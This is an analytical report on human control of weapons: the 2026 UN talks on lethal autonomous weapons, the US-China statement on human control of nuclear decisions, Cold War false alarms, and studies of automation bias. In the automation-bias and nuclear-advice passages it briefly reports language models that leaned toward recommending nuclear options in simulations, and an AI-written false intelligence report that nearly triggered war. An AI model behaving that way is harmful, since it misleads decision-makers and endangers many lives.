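In the final week of talks, which began on 31 August 2026, the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Delegations spent hours on the change, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), one of several unofficial automatic transcripts. Israel supported it because the original phrase, read as a single idea, could suggest that a person must keep controlling the system while it operates. In its view, people can also exercise judgment when they design the system, choose its settings, plan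 the mission and decide to activate it. The United Kingdom added that human mechanisms are only some of the controls that lawful use may require. For example, a software limit that keeps a weapon inside a set area of sea is a control, though no person operates it.

Portugal had insisted that control must be inherently human. Greece preferred the earlier ordering but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise control. Bangladesh warned that control exercised "directly or indirectly" should not become merely remote or procedural.

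The ICRC took a middle position on the law. It told the group that existing rules don't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, but do require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Users must therefore be able to anticipate, direct and limit what the weapon does. The commander at sea can satisfy this with good reconnaissance and a short timer. Some delegations wanted more, including wording that would keep people able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this wording implied constant control, which it thought contradicted the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds.

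### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair presented it to states the following week, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report's elements require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and specify how people exercise them. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise them directly or indirectly.

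The report also describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, which the group had long been unable to agree on. Another United Nations transcript shows that, hours before adoption, the chair recorded how the group understood this paragraph. On that understanding, a system is judged by what it can do, regardless of what it was designed for. A weapon falls outside the description if the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. It falls under the description if they give it only a class of targets and it determines which members of that class to attack. The American directive draws a very similar line between a target group and a type of target. The commander's weapon counts as autonomous because it is instructed to attack any warship in the square.

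The specific measures were much weaker by the time they were adopted. The December draft listed steps that states should take to ensure human judgement and control, and other steps for the rest of a weapon's life. Statements from the final days and afterwards show what happened to the main ones.

| Measure in the drafts | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations and giving due regard to ethics | The adopted elements include measures on responsibility and accountability. The reference to ethics is gone, according to Human Rights Watch. |
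| Make sure that users can anticipate and control the effects, by limiting target types, duration, area and number of engagements | The adopted text requires that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The limit on engagements had dropped out of the chair's text by the final week, when the ICRC and others asked for it back. |
| Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a person | Türkiye still referred to this measure hours before adoption. France later listed it as missing. |
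| Be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or build in a way for it to deactivate or destroy itself | Neither France nor Human Rights Watch listed this among the losses. |
| Restrict use to a defined perimeter and to military objects | The draft of July 2026 no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature, to the ICRC's regret. |
| Review weapons again after significant modifications | France listed this as missing. The United States said that the group needed more time on it. |
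| Make the weapon's functions predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | The final text contains no reference to any of these, according to Human Rights Watch. |

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text. It adds that the final version does not mention design and development, and refers only to international humanitarian law, where earlier drafts covered all international law. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of measures on how to apply human judgment and control in practice.

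The most serious loss may be the measure on mission parameters. If a weapon can change its own search area or target list, it may carry out a different attack from the one its commander judged in advance. Türkiye had read the measure as allowing any autonomous function within parameters a person had already authorised, so the measure would have prevented little that a careful commander wants to do.

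Removing the references to design is also awkward for the states that argued for indirect control. Israel and the United Kingdom had both said that people exercise judgment and control through decisions made well before an attack, and design decisions are among the main ones. If they are right, a text that relies on indirect control should include more about design. The adopted report still includes measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, which partly fills the gap.

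The text may not cover a system whose operator has to approve targets in a hurry. Its description includes a machine that could fire by itself, even if the army has set it to wait for approval, because the description is based on capability. It probably doesn't include a system that can only recommend targets, so the requirement of control and human judgment wouldn't apply to that system, though the ordinary law of armed conflict still would. The December draft asked states to reduce automation bias and provide understandable controls, which would help an operator who has enough time to use them.

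None of this is binding. In a United Nations transcript from the day before adoption, France reminded delegations that they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the chair explained that he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquisition partly because some states thought "shall" sounded like treaty language. The next day, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and doesn't require constant direct control.

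States have agreed that people must exercise judgment over these weapons and can do so in advance. They have not agreed on how much those people must know, how long a judgment remains valid, or what the weapon must do when circumstances change. This agreement is closer to "appropriate levels of human judgment" than to what Article 36 had in mind, and the United States praised the paragraphs on control and judgment as critical advances. Still, Russia, China, India and the United States all accepted the report, so a government among them that now called human judgment unnecessary would contradict a text it had approved.

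### The limits the ICRC wants to add

The ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but thought a treaty needed more. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions that don't depend on the quality of anyone's judgment.

The first is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The proposed wording covers any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and any weapon whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law, because it could attack civilians, or soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

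The second addition would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and can quickly stop being lawful targets. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon launched while the troops are aboard might arrive after the passengers have returned. A warship doesn't change in this way, so a judgment that it is a lawful target stays sound for longer.

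The commander's weapon would satisfy both rules. It would probably kill much of the crew, but its target profile represents a ship. The ICRC's case for treating it differently from a weapon that looks for sailors is mostly that a sensor can recognise a warship far more reliably than it can recognise a man who has stopped fighting. The weapon might still fail to recognise that a warship has surrendered, though this problem is rarer.

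These rules would be much easier to check than a requirement of judgment, because an inspector can find out whether a target profile represents people without deciding whether a commander thought hard enough. They are also blunter, since a defensive gun that fired on armed attackers climbing a fence would be illegal even if an attentive officer had switched it on knowing that no civilian was within miles.

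### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the convention's Review Conference, which meets every five years. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November, after overnight talks.

Supporters of a treaty wanted formal negotiations to start. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the elements. By September the count was 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. Austria had argued in September that another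 round of discussion wouldn't resolve any of the questions still open after ten years.

Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. It called human control important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide on the forms and methods. It also expected autonomous weapons to bring large advantages, including for compliance with humanitarian law. At the conference, Russia obstructed tighter limits by dragging out the talks, according to a Guardian report relayed in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

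The United States also opposed binding rules, but it proposed a fuller plan for further work. In September it asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions each year, smaller groups on particular legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges between states about how they apply the law to these weapons. Such exchanges could give outsiders some idea of what "appropriate" means in practice, which the Pentagon's confidential reviews don't.

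The conference settled on a two-year mandate to "develop" an instrument. Its president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The experts will also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The ICRC regretted that states had missed the chance to begin negotiations at once, and repeated its call for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people.

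The change of verb matters less than the consensus rule. A group that is only developing an instrument can still write a good one, but Russia or the United States will be able to block a binding protocol as easily in 2028 as in 2026. Supporters could then turn to the UN General Assembly, where they don't need unanimity. States did this with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, within days of three governments blocking consensus on it. Supporters may have the votes. In a General Assembly committee in October, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to the ICRC. But South Africa and South Korea have warned against splitting the work between forums, and the major military powers could decline to join a treaty they hadn't helped to write. They could also decline to join a protocol under the convention, but they would at least have agreed to its text.

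## What does human control over nuclear use cover?

While the Geneva group was still arguing over its draft, the United States and China agreed on a much shorter statement about nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House's official summary, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

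This sentence does not specify which human must be in control, what that person must know, or whether the requirement covers the machines that report an attack.

### What the two governments said

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. According to the White House transcript, he called it a "straightforward proposition" and a basic principle to build on. He was concerned about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on anything in either field, though he didn't think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He also said the incoming Trump administration had given no assurances about continuing the agreement.

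The Chinese accounts closely match the American one. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) reports that the two presidents "stressed" the same need in the same words. A spokesperson's summary released a few hours later, the ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), used "affirmed" instead, listed the point among the meeting's "common understandings" and added that both sides wanted prudence in military AI. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes human control, "instead of AI", over the decision, which rules out AI making the decision but not advising on it.

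A reporter asked Sullivan whether China had changed its position, since it had recently refused to endorse a document on military AI at a summit in Seoul. He left that for Beijing to answer. The Seoul document called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision. China may therefore have accepted the Lima sentence without changing its position, although the Seoul document contained much else that it could have disliked.

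The Lima sentence is a political statement, not a treaty, and provides for no inspections, reporting or penalties. Verification would be very difficult anyway. Inspectors can count missiles, but to find out how a state's leader learns of an attack, they would need access to the state's most secret software and procedures. Even with that access, seeing a person beside a button would prove little about human control.

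However, the narrow promise may not need much enforcement, because few leaders want a machine to take this decision away from them. Both governments have much less incentive to keep machines out of the warnings and advice that leaders receive, where speed is attractive and the leader still appears to be in charge.

### Broader promises by other governments

The United States, Britain and France had already promised more. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The three governments had made nearly the same promise that summer in a joint paper on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. "Informing" covers the warning and advice that precede the decision, and "executing" covers what happens after the order. "Critical"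 leaves some room, since a government could decide that software for sorting satellite data isn't critical.

Congress put part of this into law in December 2024. Section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It lists the functioning of the weapons, the checks that an order comes from the command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. These safeguards mostly concern what happens after the decision, so software that misled the president about an incoming attack wouldn't obviously compromise them. A nuclear clause in the Senate's 2026 defence bill would add to this policy.

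Russia's published deterrence policy, which Vladimir Putin revised three days after the Lima meeting, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president but doesn't address AI. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that at an exchange of views on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, many participants stressed that humans must make decisions on nuclear use, but Russia's representative adamantly opposed any binding measures.

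### Perimeter

Russia also inherited Perimeter, the system that comes closest to an automatic nuclear response. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. It entered service in 1985 and was meant to let the Soviet Union retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers, especially Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the missile forces.

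Soviet leaders would reportedly have switched on Perimeter, a system for retaliating after a nuclear attack, during a crisis. It would then check seismic, light and radiation sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and test whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, launch authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country transmitting launch orders to the missiles below. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers but rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but outsiders don't know how it works now.

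A person still makes the final decision in this arrangement, so it could satisfy the Lima sentence. But the officers would have little information beyond the machine's output, and a machine would have determined that they, rather than anyone in Moscow, now held the authority. Their control would depend on whether they felt free to refuse.

Britain addresses the same problem with sealed letters, which each new prime minister writes to tell the commanders of the missile submarines what to do if an enemy has destroyed the government. The prime minister is also deciding in advance about circumstances nobody can foresee in detail, but a submarine commander has to establish that the government is gone before opening the letter.

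### The United Nations votes

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) asks for more than the Lima affirmation provides. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, which carry warnings to leaders and orders to forces. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution takes note of the Lima affirmation and of the French and British promise, but cites no such statement by Russia.

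*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the resolution passed its committee vote on 6 November by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations list of opponents includes the United States, Britain, France and Russia. As RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, pointed out, every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which means China abstained.

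Britain and France voted against the resolution even though it quotes their own promise, possibly because it also calls total nuclear disarmament the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use. No government that relies on these weapons would be eager to endorse that claim. Klare reports that the American delegation objected to a companion resolution on military AI because it feared a "global governance regime" for the technology. Governments willing to promise human control on their own terms may therefore not want an international body to define it, and a vote against the nuclear resolution doesn't show that they want machines to decide on nuclear use.

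The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for 2026. In October 2026, India told the disarmament committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports.

### Did Trump and Xi reaffirm the promise?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They discussed human control of AI, but in the public statements from these meetings they did not clearly reaffirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

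In Beijing they agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The September meeting gave the dialogue a name, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in the American version, and added a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes the Chinese readout's statement that "AI must be kept under human control". This resembles the Lima sentence but applies to AI in general rather than to a particular decision. The analysis also notes that the new arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification. They could still be useful in a nuclear crisis. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both leaders should quickly hear of any incident affecting nuclear command.

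After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the broader claim that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This could include the Lima promise, since any nuclear strike would presumably be a major military action. But Bessent was describing a conversation, and being "involved" in a decision is a weaker role than controlling it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports Xinhua's version, in which Xi spoke only of working together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

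Trump and Xi also issued a declaration with Putin in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that all three reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on nuclear risks without setting a date. The reaffirmed statement is about whether anyone should fight a nuclear war, not who or what decides to start one.

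Some experts want the two governments to be more specific. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes explicitly banning AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because without one both countries could use the same words while allowing different amounts of machine autonomy.

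### From the sensor to the launch

Following one launch clarifies the difference between controlling a decision and controlling everything that leads up to it. Under the American procedure, which is the best known, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Advisers may object, but they cannot veto the order.

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. Russia knows where America's land-based missile silos are. If the president wants to use those missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them, every step up to launch has to happen within that half hour. The times below are rough because public estimates differ by several minutes. The last two columns compare plain readings of the Lima sentence and of the broader promise that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022.

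| Step | Minutes after the enemy launches | Does the Lima sentence cover it? | Does the 2022 promise cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the heat of the rockets. Radars pick up the warheads later. | Satellites within 1, radars after about 10 | No | Yes, as far as the action is "critical" |
| Officers assess whether the attack is real and report their confidence. | 1–5 | No | Yes |
| Commanders brief the president and present prepared strike options. | 5–8 | Unclear | Yes |
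| The president decides whether to launch, and which option to use. | 8–18 | Yes | Yes |
| The president proves his identity with a code, and the Pentagon sends the order. | 18–20 | Unclear | Yes |
| Crews check the order and launch. | 20–25 | No | Yes |

The president gets about ten minutes in this schedule, and less if aides take time to find him. The second confirmation, from radar, may arrive after he has started deliberating.

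A missile from a submarine near the American coast could hit Washington in 10 to 15 minutes, or sooner on a low trajectory. The other steps in the table would take all of that time, even with no safety margin. Officers would have to rush the assessment or shorten the briefing to seconds, and the president might have to decide while boarding a helicopter. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

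These limits apply to silo-based missiles and to leaders who may be about to die. Submarines at sea can survive an attack and retaliate hours later, and a president considering using nuclear weapons first may have days to decide. Much of the time pressure therefore comes from wanting to be able to launch on warning, before any warhead has exploded. The Pentagon believes China is moving towards the same option as it builds silos and warning satellites.

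On a broad reading, "control over the decision" would also include whatever gives the leader a fair chance to decide well. But a government that wanted to automate everything else listed in the table could point out that the Lima sentence mentions only the decision.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed a training scenario into the live warning computer. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that none had detected a launch. Within about six minutes they concluded the alarm was false. By then, fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, though the president was not on board.

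On 3 June 1980, a 46-cent computer chip failed in a device that relayed warnings to the command posts. The failure put stray 2s into the count of incoming missiles, so screens showed 2 missiles, then 200, then more. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers became suspicious because the count changed erratically and the screens at different headquarters did not match. They checked the sensors, which had detected nothing. The fault recurred three days later and caused another alert.

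In both cases, the computers had failed somewhere between the sensors and the screen. The officers had very good evidence because they could get the sensor data by another route.

Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet duty officer at a bunker south of Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, but operators watching the satellite's images saw no missiles. Ground radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, because missiles from the United States would still have been below their horizon. Petrov reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and had faults. He reported a malfunction to his superiors. Investigators later concluded that the satellite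 had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket flames.

Petrov later said he had been only about half sure. He relied mainly on an assumption about American strategy, which would have misled him if an enemy had first tried to kill the Soviet leadership with a few missiles. The images gave him some independent evidence, but he contributed mainly by being willing to doubt a high-confidence computer warning, which automation bias makes difficult.

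We should be careful about drawing conclusions from these cases. There has never been a real nuclear missile attack, so every sceptic who rejected a warning of one has turned out to be right. We don't know how often the same officers would have dismissed a genuine warning. But they only had to keep their superiors from treating the warning as confirmed while more evidence came in.

In all three alarms, people caught the error during the assessment, before any leader had a decision to make. Petrov had no authority to launch. If software had been doing his job and had passed the warning up, the Soviet leader would still have had full authority over whether to fire. The Lima sentence protects that authority, but it wouldn't require a person to do Petrov's job.

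### A leader who sees only filtered warnings

Leaders have always depended on machines to tell them about missiles thousands of miles away, so a leader doesn't lose control just because software has processed the warning. The officers in 1979 also relied on machines when they checked the satellites and radars, but they were better informed than someone looking only at the screen because the two sources could fail separately.

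An example with invented figures shows how much the independence of warning systems matters. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on an ordinary day is one in ten million, and a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm one day in a thousand. When its alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is about one in 10,000. If a second system with the same record also raises an alarm that day, and the two systems' false alarms are independent, the chance rises to about one in eleven. But if both systems take their data from the same faulty computer, the second alarm adds no information, and the chance is still about one in 10,000.

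A leader therefore needs to know how the warnings are related as well as how many there are. AI could make that relationship harder to see. Software that combines satellite and radar data into a single confidence score may be more accurate on average than either source, but it can also hide the disagreement between them that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980. If the president's briefer can report only a confidence score of 97%, the president has no way to check it in ten minutes.

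In that position, the leader has real control over how to respond to an attack but only nominal control over whether to believe one is happening. The decision can still be meaningful, because the leader may have other reasons to doubt the alarm, such as a calm political situation or a telephone call to the other capital. These reasons are weakest in a crisis, when they matter most. If the chance of an attack that day were one in a thousand, a single alarm from the system in the example would raise it to about one in two.

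The leader also has more control if waiting is a real option. A leader whose submarines can retaliate tomorrow does not have to act on a doubtful warning today. A leader who believes the only choices are to fire now or lose the weapons has the same formal authority, but an error earlier in the chain does much more damage.

AI advice can also influence the decision without misreporting any facts. War on the Rocks cites research in which some large language models were more inclined to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. It also describes a false intelligence report, written by AI, that almost brought the United States and China to war in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran. How close the two countries came is hard to assess without knowing who had seen the report and what those people were about to do. But the case shows that errors can reach decision-makers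 through ordinary intelligence work as well as through the missile warning system.

### Could AI give people more time?

AI might improve the steps that went wrong. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, suggests that AI could continuously monitor the health of command systems during a crisis and make early warning faster and better at identifying the type of attack. A health monitor might have detected in 1980 that the missile counts had no source in the sensor data. Better image analysis might have recognised the sunlit clouds in 1983. If software could complete in one minute an assessment that takes officers four, the president would have thirteen minutes instead of ten.

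Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, argues that machine learning could reduce human error and bias in nuclear decisions when the danger is greatest, but warns that its limitations could also raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning". Nuclear command systems have included some automation for decades, but *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024) argues that deep learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, poses a different and larger set of problems. One is that nobody can train or test such software on real nuclear attacks. Engineers have to use simulations, which contain only the kinds of attack and false alarm that somebody has thought of, and probably would not have included the clouds that caused the 1983 false alarm.

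This is a reason to use AI as an additional check while keeping officers able to contact the radar station. A program that can only flag reasons to doubt a warning would be safer than one that can raise the alarm by itself. It could still lead officers to ignore a real attack, but a country with submarines at sea can survive that error better than it can survive a mistaken launch.

The leader may also not benefit from any time saved. Commanders could use it to wait longer before alerting the president, or an adversary could respond with faster missiles. NTI doubts that anyone can justify fighting a nuclear war at machine speed when the weapons exist mainly to deter one.

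Yarynich defended Perimeter on similar grounds. He argued that if Soviet leaders knew retaliation was assured even after their deaths, they could wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching in haste. The argument holds only if the leaders trust the system and the system does not register another event as an attack. Submarines offer similar reassurance and involve more people. A government that gave up launching on warning would give its leader hours more to decide, far more time than faster software could save, but it would have to accept that it might lose its silo-based missiles.

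## Do people who check a machine's output still exercise judgment?

The officers who dismissed the nuclear false alarms had good reasons for suspicion and knew how serious a mistake could be. Most people who check a machine's output have the duller job of reviewing one result after another, nearly all of them correct, and are supposed to notice the occasional wrong one.

People who rely too heavily on a machine make two kinds of error. They make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. For example, software that proposes targets for air strikes might label a hay trailer as a rocket launcher, and the operator might approve the strike without looking closely at the video, which shows the hay. They make an error of omission when they miss something because the machine didn't flag it. If the software marks only launchers, the operator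 might not notice a bus driving towards a real one.

Requiring an operator to approve each strike gives them a chance to catch the mislabelled trailer, but it may help little with the bus, because the bus never comes up for approval.

### Why people defer

Researchers have proposed several causes of deference to a machine's output, all of which can operate at once. One is that checking takes effort, and people can skip it by accepting the machine's answer. To verify a target properly, an operator may have to find the video, compare it with a map and call someone who knows the area. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of generative AI in medical education, reports that users defer more when an output is harder to verify.

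People also learn to trust machines that are usually right. This is mostly reasonable, since 500 correct outputs are good evidence that the next one will be correct. But people learn this trust from ordinary cases and apply it to unusual ones, where the machine is more likely to fail. Improving a machine can therefore make people worse at checking it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments which found that people made significantly more errors of misplaced trust with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

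Attention also matters, because operators usually have other things to do. In experiments that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 1993, people often missed an automated system's failures while handling other tasks, but not when monitoring the system was their only task.

The last of the usual explanations is diffused responsibility. People often put in less effort in a group than alone, and an operator may similarly treat the machine as a colleague whose job is to keep watch.

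### Students with a flight computer

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Whenever a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint, they had to press the right button. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events and give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

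The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed these wrong instructions an average of 3.92 times out of six. Nearly a quarter of them followed the aid every time, and only one never did.

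These students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, below its true rate of 94%, yet they still followed it over instruments they knew to be perfect. Students who said that the aid improved their accuracy or let them offload responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. That fits the explanations above, although the students answered these questions after the flights and may have been making sense of what they had already done.

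Students who had the aid also did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. An organisation that cared only about the total would want the aid. But a rule that relies on students to catch the aid's mistakes has weak support, because they did so only about a third of the time when it gave a wrong instruction.

Skitka then tested whether people see the contrary evidence and discount it, or never look. In three further studies, participants read scenarios about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear plant. The scenarios gave the computer's recommendation and the gauges' readings side by side, with the reliability of each. Participants showed no systematic preference for the computer. When both sources recommended doing something, they followed the more reliable one. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had mostly failed to look.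 This is fairly encouraging, because designers can make evidence easier to see, whereas a fixed belief that computers are more reliable would be harder to change.

### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied what people do when nothing on the screen shows the right answer, unlike in the simulator, where the students could have read it off a gauge.

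In each of 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but its opinions were in fact random. Nobody told the participants whether any answer was correct.

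The experimenters tested 135 students in a laboratory and then 423 American adults online. When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification in 58% of cases and the online group in 67%. The students' accuracy fell from 72% on their first answers to 54% after the robot disagreed, and the online group's fell from 65% to 41%. Reversal rates were similar for decisions about whether to fire. The robot's appearance made little difference. People deferred to a talking humanoid 68% of the time and to a machine that mostly used a text box 65% of the time.

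These results are alarming, but the participants' decisions to switch were more reasonable than they may seem. Someone who is right 72% of the time and believes the robot is right 80% of the time should expect the robot to be right in about 61% of their disagreements, if their mistakes are independent. Given that belief, switching is sensible. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Their mistake was believing this with no evidence beyond the robot's fluent manner. An operator who doesn't know how often the software is wrong, and in what conditions, is in the same position.

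Two details are mildly reassuring. People were less willing to change their initial judgment from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. They were also more likely to keep their first answer if they had been confident in it or if it was right. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task bears no resemblance to real military targeting, and they want the work repeated with soldiers and police.

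### Does knowing about AI help?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its tail. They then got advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and the advice was randomly right or wrong. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

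Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they got advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

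The differences are modest, and switching isn't always a mistake, because some of the advice was correct. The expert group's low switching rate could reflect better judgment or stubbornness, but another result favours better judgment. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share who used the AI's advice correctly rose from about half to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

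In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier sample. When given advice, the cadets switched in 14% of rounds and the civilians in 23%. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested, while the civilians hardly responded to that difference. Kahn and colleagues think this suggests that military education can produce better-calibrated trust, though they acknowledge they can't prove that training was the cause.

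A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that people who can do the task themselves need less help. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, and Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who do well in practice switch less. The cadets' response to testing is harder to explain this way. It is also the more encouraging result, because it suggests officers will use information about a machine's reliability if somebody gives it to them.

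### Experienced people and current models

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes 46 physicians who answered clinical questions, a task close to their own work, first alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. When the model disagreed with them and cited a source that seemed to support its answer, physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer 77% of the time, compared with 34% without a citation. But physicians who had been right resisted the model's wrong answer only 35% of the time when it came with such a citation, compared with 92% without one.

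Those figures depend on the physicians' own ratings of whether a source supported an answer. Some wrong answers may have been so persuasive that physicians both rated them as supported and agreed with them. Even so, a citation appears to have made people more willing to follow the model, whether or not the model was right.

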